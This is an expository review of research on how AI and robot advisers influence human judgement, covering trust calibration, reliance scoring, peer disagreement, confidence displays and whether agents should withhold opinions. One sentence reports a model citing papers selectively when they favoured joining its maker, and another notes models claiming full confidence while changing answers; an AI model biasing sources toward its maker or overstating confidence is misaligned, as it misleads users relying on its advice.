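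People seldom know how large an agent's errors are, so they judge its ability by other signs, and studies of "capability" differ in what they examine. Actual accuracy is how close an agent's answers come to the truth. Stated expertise is what people hear about its ability, for example that it is a specialist system. People also infer ability from the kind of agent it is, how it looks and how it behaves. A role such as supervisor gives an agent authority, whether or not it has any ability. An agent can have one of these without the others. For example, a hospital program could be right 95% of the time even though its makers call it experimental, its messages sound hesitant and nobody has to follow its advice.

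### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

In *Social influences in the digital era*, Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) kept actual accuracy equal and changed only who seemed to have given an answer. In the first of two online studies, 156 people estimated the number of white dots in pictures containing between 138 and 288 of them. They saw each picture for seven seconds, too short a time to count the dots. In a second round, they saw two other estimates before answering, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. For about half the participants, the AI's estimate was 15% too high and the human's 15% too low. For the rest, it was the other way round.

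People's estimates of the number of dots ended up closer to the AI's than to the human's. On average, they differed from the AI's estimate by 26% of the person's own answer and from the human's by 31%, a small but statistically significant difference. When asked which source had been more accurate, 121 people chose the AI, 21 the human and 14 neither, although both had been equally wrong. Most of those who chose the AI mentioned its analytical abilities.

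These percentages measure how close people's answers were to each source's estimate, not how far they had moved. If every answer had fallen between the two estimates, the two averages would have added up to at most about 35%, but they add up to 57%. Some people's answers must have stayed well outside that range, so the AI's advantage over the human doesn't mean that people adopted its answer.

In a third round, people judged the same pictures without help. On average, their estimates were 35 dots higher than in the first round if the AI had overestimated, and 16 dots higher if it had underestimated. The AI's influence therefore continued after its help ended, at least until the end of the session.

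For the second study, Riva and colleagues showed 102 other people eight drawings from Dixit, the card game in which three toy robots had influenced players. Each drawing came with two suitable words, one labelled as a human's suggestion and the other as an AI's. The researchers assigned the labels at random. Participants marked which word fitted better on an 11-point scale with one word at each end. This time they slightly favoured the human's word. Their average answer was 4.74 steps from the human's word and 5.26 from the AI's.

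Riva and colleagues conclude that people follow whichever source they expect to be better at the task. Their evidence is stronger for the dots than for the drawings. In the second study, 45 people thought the human had been more accurate, 29 thought the AI had, and 28 thought neither had, which is not significantly different from an even split. The researchers also suggest that seeing a human's answer beside the AI's may have drawn attention to what the AI lacked. The players in the picture game had no human alternative to the robots.

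Gaudiello and colleagues found a similar pattern with a physical robot, iCub. In their experiment, 56 adults compared sounds, colours and the weights of bottles. They also judged which of two objects mattered more in a given situation, such as an umbrella or a raincoat in the rain. After each answer, iCub gave its own, and the person could switch. On average, people adopted iCub's answer in 31.5% of disagreements about sounds, colours and weights, but in only 19.9% of those about everyday situations. Nearly half never switched to iCub's answer on an everyday question.

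A hidden operator chose iCub's answers. Several participants said they trusted the robot's perception more than their own, but a musician said she preferred to rely on her own ear. As in the length experiment, people seem to have thought highly of iCub's senses before they had any evidence of its accuracy.

However, iCub contradicted every answer to the everyday questions but only some answers to the perceptual ones. When a perceptual question had an obvious answer, iCub agreed with the participant, because people in early tests had suspected that it was contradicting them on purpose. It disagreed only on doubtful questions, such as which of two equally heavy bottles was heavier. People may have been surer of their answers to the everyday questions than to these doubtful ones, in which case they would have resisted any adviser more on the everyday questions.

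### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Some studies find that people prefer a machine's advice to a human's ("algorithm appreciation"), while others find that people are reluctant to use a machine's advice ("algorithm aversion"). Hou and Jung (2021) proposed that much of this conflict comes from how experimenters describe the advisers. According to the summary of their argument in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), people accept an artificial agent's advice when a study presents the agent as powerful and competent, and reject it when a study presents the agent as less competent than humans.

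An experiment meant to compare human and machine advisers can also end up comparing an expert with a novice. One experimenter might compare "another participant" with "a system trained on a million cases", while another might compare "an experienced doctor" with "a computer program". Hou and Jung produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another by changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm. Differences in how competent people thought the advisers were accounted for these results.

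This also fits the dot-counting study if the word "AI" by itself suggests skill at counting. It fits the face-photograph experiment less well, because stating the AI's accuracy there hardly changed how people used its advice. Perhaps a description such as "expert" creates a stronger impression than a percentage.

Aydin and Malle doubt that perceived competence fully explains an agent's influence. They asked 196 people how strongly they supported granting a prisoner parole and accepting a defendant's insanity plea. Participants then read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor" and answered again on the same 100-point scale. Arguments for parole raised support by 5.1 points on average, and arguments against it lowered support by 8.9. For the insanity plea, the shifts were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The AI and human advisors did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

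People nevertheless approved of the AI less. In the insanity case, the AI's approval rating was 49 out of 100 and the human's was 59. The gap in the parole case was similar but not quite statistically significant. In a second study, 211 people heard the human and the AI argue opposite sides of one case. Again the two were about equally persuasive, but people trusted the AI less. The gap was small for trust in performance (3.1 for the AI and 3.5 for the human) and larger for trust in morals (2.5 for the AI and 3.5 for the human).

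So people can follow an adviser they don't much like or trust, and trust questionnaires may predict influence poorly. Aydin and Malle suggest that people judge the content of advice separately from its source. However, both advisers gave arguments that participants could assess. If the advisers had given only a verdict, participants would have had only the source to judge, and its apparent competence might have mattered more.

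Changing an AI's manner can also make people like it more but follow it less. According to Georgia Tech, research by Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people rated human-like agents more highly but were more likely to obey an AI that sounded robotic. This may be because people associate a mechanical voice with precision.

### Authority

*Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) distinguishes expert power, which comes from knowledge, from legitimate power, which comes from a recognised position. A supervisor can use legitimate power to overrule an employee who knows more about the matter. Experiments that give robots legitimate power have produced conflicting results.

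Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had a robot suggest different answers to people doing difficult attention and memory tasks. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and more persuasive when it controlled rewards than when it controlled penalties. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson said the researchers had expected the authority to be more persuasive, as it typically is among humans. His explanation is that an authority has to seem legitimate, and people may not grant a robot that status. The robot may also have seemed domineering or threatening to their independence.

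Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, reached the seemingly contrary conclusion that robots in power can influence decisions more than humans do. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people in the experiment worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them significantly more.

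Both results can be true because they involve different comparisons. Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot in authority with a robot peer. Hou, Lee and Jung compared two teammates, only one of whom had authority. A robot manager could be less persuasive than a robot colleague and still have more influence than a human without authority.

How people come to accept a robot's authority probably matters too. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a study by Sembroski and colleagues in which people usually followed a human's instructions over a robot's, but followed the robot when it belonged to their own group and the human had little authority. *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examines legitimacy as a reason people do or don't comply with robots in charge.

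People can obey a robot without adopting its opinion. In a cooking experiment by Karli et al. (2023), people tended to comply with a robot supervisor even when it was wrong. A cook may add the wrong ingredient because the supervisor said so and still think it's a mistake. That would be public compliance, whereas someone who changes their answer on a memory task because the robot seems to remember better has accepted its judgement as evidence. Experimenters could tell the two apart by asking people privately for their own view after they carry out the instruction.

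### Mistakes that people could detect

Mistakes should reduce an agent's influence if people notice them. In the picture game, people seemed to follow the robots less after the robots had misled them, but the evidence was weak. Two studies in Swedish schools looked at mistakes that students knew enough to recognise.

In the first study, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 students from one class each solved a three-part geometry problem with a Furhat robot. Without the students knowing, one of two experimenters in the room selected the robot's lines from a prepared list. The robot cooperated on the first two parts. In the last part, angle Y was twice angle a by a rule the students had learned in class, but the robot claimed it was four times as large. Every student gave some sign of knowing the correct approach, all but one of them before the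 robot made its claim.

Only three of the 22 students accepted the wrong answer on the robot's opinion alone, as soon as it disagreed with them. The other 19 argued with it, and the robot replied with up to six assertions, for example that it remembered the rule or that Y looked larger than twice a. Eleven of these students gave in and eight held out. Some of the 11 may have agreed just to end the discussion, and the 19 might have needed less persuasion from a robot they had known for longer.

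How the robot's mistake affected students' trust depended on whether they had accepted it. Students who eventually gave in and those who held out started with the same average trust in the robot's mathematical knowledge, 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Right after the task, trust had risen in the first group and fallen in the second. The gap had mostly closed about ten minutes later, though students were then asked about the robot as a partner for such exercises. An agent may therefore seem more competent after making an error if it persuades someone to accept that error.

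Students who resisted the agent's influence had a higher opinion of their own mathematical ability. The researchers treat such patterns as ideas for later studies because there were so few students, 19 of them boys from the same technical programme.

In the second, larger study, *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 students answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits. After a student answered a question, a robot gave its own answer with four arguments, and the student answered again. The robot was right about six questions and wrong about the two easiest. It never told students whether an answer was correct. The table shows how their accuracy changed, calculated from the published counts.

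| Questions | Correct before hearing the robot | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six on which the robot was right | 61% | 95% |
| Two on which the robot was wrong | 56% | 14% |
| All eight | 60% | 75% |

Students ended up exactly as accurate as the robot, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. They followed it in 117 of the 139 cases where it disagreed with their first answer. They did so 88% of the time when it was right and 76% of the time when it was wrong, but this difference was not significant in an analysis that controlled for question difficulty. Because the robot's wrong answers were all on easy questions, the study can't fully separate the effect of its mistakes from the effect of easy questions.

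The students judged the robot's overall record accurately, estimating on average that it had been right 78% of the time. But knowing that an adviser is wrong about one question in four isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong. To do that, the students had to find the faulty arguments, and they mostly didn't.

The robot's manner also seemed to matter. On four of the questions it answered correctly, it acted certain, neutral or uncertain, depending on the group. It spoke faster and smiled to seem certain, and paused and looked away to seem uncertain. Students who at first disagreed with the robot then followed it 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when neutral and 71.4% when uncertain. The researchers found a significant difference between certain and uncertain, but those percentages correspond to 17 of 18 cases and 10 of 14, so the result rests on only five refusals. Most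 students who had disagreed with the robot still followed it when it seemed uncertain.

Neither study had a group who reconsidered their answers without a robot, and the robots gave reasons as well as opinions. The studies therefore show that students had difficulty resisting a robot that was wrong but could argue for its answer, but not how much of that difficulty was due to the robot's opinion alone.

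People can also agree with a robot's mistake because they make the same one. Polakow, Laban and colleagues tested this in *Social robot advisors* (2022) with 50 people in Israel and two Nao robots. One robot committed the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. It might say there was a 50% chance that suspect D was a robber and a 70% chance that suspects C and D had committed the robberies together. Those figures can't both be right, because D is a robber in every case where both suspects are. The other robot's figures avoided this error. Participants chose which robot they agreed with, twice in a detective story and twice in an art auction.

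People chose the illogical robot 61% of the time in the auction, which was significantly more than half, and 54% of the time in the detective story, which was not. Polakow and colleagues take this as evidence that context matters, since art is more subjective than detective work. But the difference between 61% and 54% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier online study, the same researchers found that people agreed more often with a logical robot.

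The illogical robot's errors were also hard to notice. At each opportunity, between 66% and 82% of participants committed the fallacy themselves. Participants couldn't reliably say how the two robots differed, and they rated them about equally intelligent. Most didn't realize the robot was making mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that people forgive a robot's mistakes.

### What more capable systems change

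As systems improve, following them becomes a better policy. Suppose a person is right about 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right 63% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 97%, it is right in 93% of disagreements. A person who always defers will then rarely be wrong to do so, but will get little practice at spotting the 7% of disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

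The remaining errors may also be hard to anticipate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

Most users ask a question only once. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, someone who asks it 20 of these questions has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. That person could reasonably conclude that the model had mastered them, although it might fail if someone reworded one. The model could look even better on everyday questions, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

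The models' weaknesses were also uneven. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a user who had only asked about text would know little about how well the same model interprets pictures. Correct factual answers can be an even weaker guide to the quality of a model's opinions. If a chatbot correctly explains the pension rules of Maya's two possible employers, she has some evidence that it understands contracts, but much less that it can weigh a higher salary against more interesting work. She is also unlikely to be able to test that later.

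The results with dots and drawings suggest that people distinguish between tasks, at least when they can compare an AI with a human, but skill in one area might still earn trust in another. Gaudiello and colleagues looked for a connection within individuals and concluded that people don't need to trust a robot's technical skill before they trust its social judgement. They based this on the only three people who followed iCub on more than half of the everyday questions, none of whom followed it more often on the perceptual ones. But these three followed it on an average of 39% of the perceptual disagreements, compared with 31.5% for the whole group. Three people are too few to show whether trust carries over.

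Good experiences with chatbots may lead students to trust an unrelated robot. In the circuits experiment, students who used language models more than average followed the robot more often on the two questions it got wrong. In the geometry study, students who gave in after a debate reported using AI much more than those who held out. However, students who are less confident in a subject may both use chatbots more and resist less. The researchers also compared many characteristics of the students, so some of these links could be due to chance.

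An experiment avoids the first of these problems by giving people different experiences of the same AI. Landes and colleagues came close to this with their ridiculous AI, which lost people's trust but later influenced them on a moral dilemma about as much as the useful one did. Their study doesn't show how a very good reputation would change an AI's influence. To test this, researchers could let people discover that an AI is right about either 70% or 97% of the questions they can check, then measure how far each group follows the same bare opinions on questions they can't.

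## What calibrated trust in an opinion requires

Someone who knows that an AI is right 97% of the time still has to decide whether to follow it on the next question. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people make such decisions about machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted their automated controllers too little and lost the benefit of them.

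Trust can match an agent's average performance and still be of little use. The students in the circuits experiment, for example, judged the robot's overall record accurately but could rarely tell which of its answers were wrong. As well as this overall match, Lee and See consider whether trust changes enough when the agent's ability changes, and whether it applies to particular functions of a machine or to the whole machine.

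Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that also depends on other things. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. The military cadets followed a robot whose morals they distrusted. To find out whether people rely on an agent appropriately, researchers have to look at the decisions those people make.

### Scoring each decision

In a judge-advisor experiment with yes-or-no questions, the first answer, the advice and the final answer show whether a person was right to switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when the person and the AI disagree.

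| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched | Justified switching |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Unjustified staying (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Switched | Unjustified switching (over-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Justified staying |

When the first answer and the advice agree, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance, because the person may have ignored the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates that use only the disagreements:

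relative AI reliance = justified switches ÷ (justified switches + unjustified stays)

relative self-reliance = justified stays ÷ (justified stays + unjustified switches)

Someone who always knew which answer was right would score 100% on both measures. In the circuits experiment, the students scored 88% on relative AI reliance but only 24% on relative self-reliance.

Many experiments report only how often people switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that eight reported a switch rate and ten used relative AI reliance. They point out that a switch rate alone can't show whether people switched on the right occasions.

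Suppose a person and an agent each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 65 right, the agent gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. On average they disagree on 41 questions, and the agent is right on 28 of them. The table shows three ways the person could switch to the agent's answer on 28 of the 41.

| When the person switches | Justified switches | Unjustified switches | Final answers correct |
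|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the agent is right | 28 | 0 | 93 |
| At random | 19 | 9 | 75 |
| Whenever the agent is wrong, and 15 other times | 15 | 13 | 67 |

The switch rate is 68% in every row, but the results range from excellent to barely better than working alone.

Even an unjustified switch isn't always a bad decision. A person who knows only the two accuracy figures does best by switching every time, which gives 80 correct answers. Thirteen of the switches will be wrong, and the usual scoring counts them as over-reliance, although the person couldn't have identified them beforehand.

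Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual scoring for this reason, noting that it can lead to contradictory diagnoses. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to have relied on it too little, yet most of the person's mistakes may come from accepting its wrong answers. The researchers propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the same two answers. People over-rely on the AI only if they follow it more often than this ideal decision-maker would.

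Their method also separates two reasons for poor results. In the example, suppose the person feels sure of 11 of the 41 disputed answers and is right about nine of them, but is right about only four of the other 30. The best policy is to keep the 11 and switch on the 30, which gives 87 correct answers. Nina switches on 30 of the disputed answers, chosen at random. Paul switches on only 15, all of which he is unsure about. Both finish with about 76 correct answers. Nina switches often enough but on the wrong questions, while Paul chooses his questions well but switches too rarely. Telling them that the agent is right 80% of the time might help Paul switch more often, but it wouldn't help Nina choose better questions.

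### When the person and the agent make the same mistakes

An agent's opinion can be evidence even for someone who has all the facts, because they may have misjudged those facts. How much the opinion adds depends on whether the agent tends to make the same mistakes. The next table compares unrelated errors with a case in which the person and the agent are both wrong on 15 of the 100 questions, though their individual scores are still 65 and 80.

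| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52 | 60 |
| Only the agent right | 28 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 15 |
| Chance that the agent is right when they disagree | 68% | 80% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 88% | 80% |

Shared errors make agreement less informative. With unrelated errors, a person who learns that the agent agrees can be 88% confident in their shared answer. With shared errors, the figure is 80%, which is the agent's usual accuracy, so the person's own answer adds nothing to the agent's. Disagreement becomes more informative, because the person also makes 15 of the agent's 20 mistakes per 100 questions, leaving only five on questions where they disagree.

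To decide how to react to an agent, people therefore need to know both how accurate it is and how much its mistakes overlap with their own. They may not notice a mistake they share with it, as happened with the robot that committed the conjunction fallacy.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated how much to revise an opinion when someone with the same evidence and equally good judgement disagrees. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues for giving both opinions equal weight. His general rule, which also covers advisers whose judgement is better or worse than yours, is that your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given beforehand of being right if the two of you disagreed. In the example above, that is 32% if the errors are unrelated and 20% if they are shared.

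Elga's main argument is about two friends who judge the winners of horse races. Suppose you think your friend is as good a judge as you are, but whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After many disagreements, you would conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd. Something similar may have happened in the length experiment, where participants rated themselves above a more accurate partner without learning the correct lengths.

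The rule doesn't require people to accept every answer from a good adviser. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one works out a share of $28 and the other $280, the friend who got $28 can reasonably stay confident, because even before doing the sum she would have thought an answer that struck her as absurd was probably wrong.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, replies that the equal-weight view lets opinions outweigh the evidence behind them. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, but one person misjudges it as 70% and another as 90%. If they split the difference, both end up at 80%. The equal-weight view implies that this is reasonable, although neither has good evidence for it. A person and a chatbot with the same misconception could reinforce each other's error in this way.

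Kelly accepts that opinions count as evidence, but only because they tend to match the facts. He compares a person's opinion to a weather machine that correctly predicts rain 70% of the time. Even a mathematician with a valid proof should become less certain of it if several colleagues independently call it faulty. Kelly objects to letting the opinion replace the facts. Disagreement is a reason for doubt, and also a reason to look at the facts again if someone still can. A person who has only the two opinions has to go by how reliable each source is.

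### Opinions that nobody can check

These calculations need a correct answer, and the question of whether Maya should leave her job may not have one. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose assessing how widely a recommendation holds instead of whether it is correct. They call this the recommendation's "epistemic warrant" and estimate it by asking a language model variations of the same question.

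For example, a model might recommend a laptop over a tablet for college students. The table shows how the tests would apply to this recommendation. The category depends on which test first produces a change of mind.

| Test | Example | Category if the model changes its recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words, ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | "Tablet or laptop?" | No warrant |
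| Make it more specific | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift it | High-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that stays the same in every test is strongly justified. If it changes when the question is more specific, that isn't necessarily a fault, since engineering students, for example, may need something different. The change shows the user which detail to settle before acting. If a chatbot advises Maya to leave but changes its advice when told that she has young children, she learns that the advice depends on something she hadn't mentioned.

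Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions with two options and no easily verified answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it changed its recommendation on 25 questions when the researchers repeated or reworded them. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 81. For another 40 questions, specialists had decided in advance which category each recommendation belonged in. The results matched the specialists' category exactly on 60% of these questions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for GPT-4.1 Nano, compared with 25% for guessing. Where the specialists preferred one option, the models recommended it whenever they passed the repetition and rewording tests.

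The researchers also asked 63 people to answer the original 100 questions, with about 21 people per question. People agreed more on questions where the models' recommendations had more warrant. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match, and was significant for six of the seven models. But agreement is weak evidence that a recommendation is good, because people can share a misconception. They can also be divided on a question that has a well-supported answer. People split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, but two Claude models gave the same recommendation in every test.

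Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model that always stuck to its recommendations would pass every test, however bad its advice. A model that favoured its own maker would also pass unless someone swapped the companies' names. The tests can therefore expose a poorly supported recommendation more easily than they can confirm a good one. They also measure only the models' behaviour, so a separate experiment would have to test whether people who saw the results would rely on the models more appropriately.

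### Stating confidence

An agent could also tell people how sure it is. This helps only if the agent is surer when it is more likely to be right, and models often fail at this. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models said they were 100% confident but changed their recommendation when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. It is also unclear what "80% confident" would mean for an opinion, because nobody can check whether such opinions are right 80% of the time.

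Even accurate statements of confidence may improve people's decisions only slightly. Suppose the agent that is right 80% of the time is always right on the half of the questions where it is confident, and right 60% of the time on the rest. A person who is right 65% of the time on both halves should follow the agent when it is confident and otherwise ignore it. They would then be right 82.5% of the time, only 2.5 percentage points more often than if they always followed the agent. The gain would be larger if the person were much better than the agent at the questions where it is not confident.

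In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw a single score for the whole response, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading behind uncertain words.

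The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The scores did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. The researchers calculated uncertainty differently for each format and deliberately kept scores that were overconfident about wrong answers, as current methods often are. The results therefore apply to typical displays of uncertainty, and accurate ones might work better.

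In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to rate both factual claims and subjective statements on a scale from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people's ratings but persuaded fewer of them to change sides. So sounding less confident doesn't necessarily reduce an agent's influence.

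When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move away from its position, though often because they misunderstood which side it was on. Hesitation may also make people reject good advice. In the circuits experiment, students followed the robot's correct answers less often when it seemed uncertain.

How an AI words its uncertainty may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance, and second opinions among those that helped. But when the second opinion came from a dissenting AI, it sometimes made people less willing to accept good advice.

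### Giving sources

Sources let people check an agent's claims without judging how confident it should be. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly. The difference probably depends on whether people read the sources. Most people did in the fact-checking experiment, but few have done so when the sources were links to outside websites.

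A source can support the facts behind an opinion, but usually not how the agent weighs them. A salary survey could confirm that Maya's new job pays well, but it can't show that the extra money is worth a longer commute. The sources may also be one-sided. For example, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper more often if the paper supported joining Anthropic. The agent's reasons can mislead too, because an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how a model reached its answer, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

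### Labelling an opinion as an opinion

A chatbot could separate its facts from its judgement, for instance by listing what is known about the two jobs and then adding, "In my opinion, you should leave." This might prompt Maya to ask whether she would weigh the facts differently. But it might make little difference, since telling people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory hardly reduced the AI's effect on their beliefs.

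*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages about public policy were no less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. The label described the AI as an "expert" trained in US policy, which may have offset any distrust. The instructions called the messages both "opinions" and "information", so the experiment couldn't show whether people treat the two differently.

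A direct test would give everyone the same facts and recommendation, but label the recommendation as an opinion for only half of them. The phrase "in my opinion" also sounds less certain, so the two versions would have to express the same confidence in some other way. Some questions should have known answers. If the label only made people switch to the recommended answer less often, they would reject some good advice along with the bad. A useful label would raise relative self-reliance without lowering relative AI reliance.

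### Whether an agent should keep its opinion to itself

Another option is for the agent to give no opinion. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) argues that AI tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that, like Miller's evaluative AI, they help people reason but leave the conclusion to them. Koon worries that people will defer more and more as life becomes more complex and AI systems become more capable but remain hard to understand. Once a system outperforms people on a narrow measure, its success becomes a reason to rely on it more, and considerations that the measure leaves out may disappear from decisions unnoticed. Koon also suggests that people may regret a bad outcome more if they can't explain the decision that led to it.

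Another reason for restraint in following an AI's opinion is that people who follow the same AI share its errors. Suppose three friends are each right 65% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. When all three give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are right 86% of the time. If they instead all adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. Each friend is more accurate than before, but they can no longer catch the AI's mistakes by comparing answers.

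In the same example, each friend's accuracy would fall from 80% to 65% if the AI withheld its opinion. Giving people evidence instead of a recommendation doesn't reliably make up for such a loss, since experiments that tried it had mixed results and often found that people took longer. If a good judge's opinion is evidence, as both Elga and Kelly believe, an agent that withholds its opinion withholds evidence. Silence doesn't make the agent neutral either, since its opinion can still affect which facts it selects.

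An agent has the strongest case for giving an opinion when it has a good record on similar questions, as a diagnostic system might. The case is weaker for Maya's decision, which depends on how much she values interesting work, and the chatbot can learn that only from her. As a compromise, the chatbot could wait until she has written down her own answer and asks for its view, then give that view and say what would change it. This would take more effort than reading a verdict, and deciding first may lead people to reject some good advice. But if the chatbot told Maya that in her position it would leave unless she expected to be bored within a year, she would know which question to think about next.
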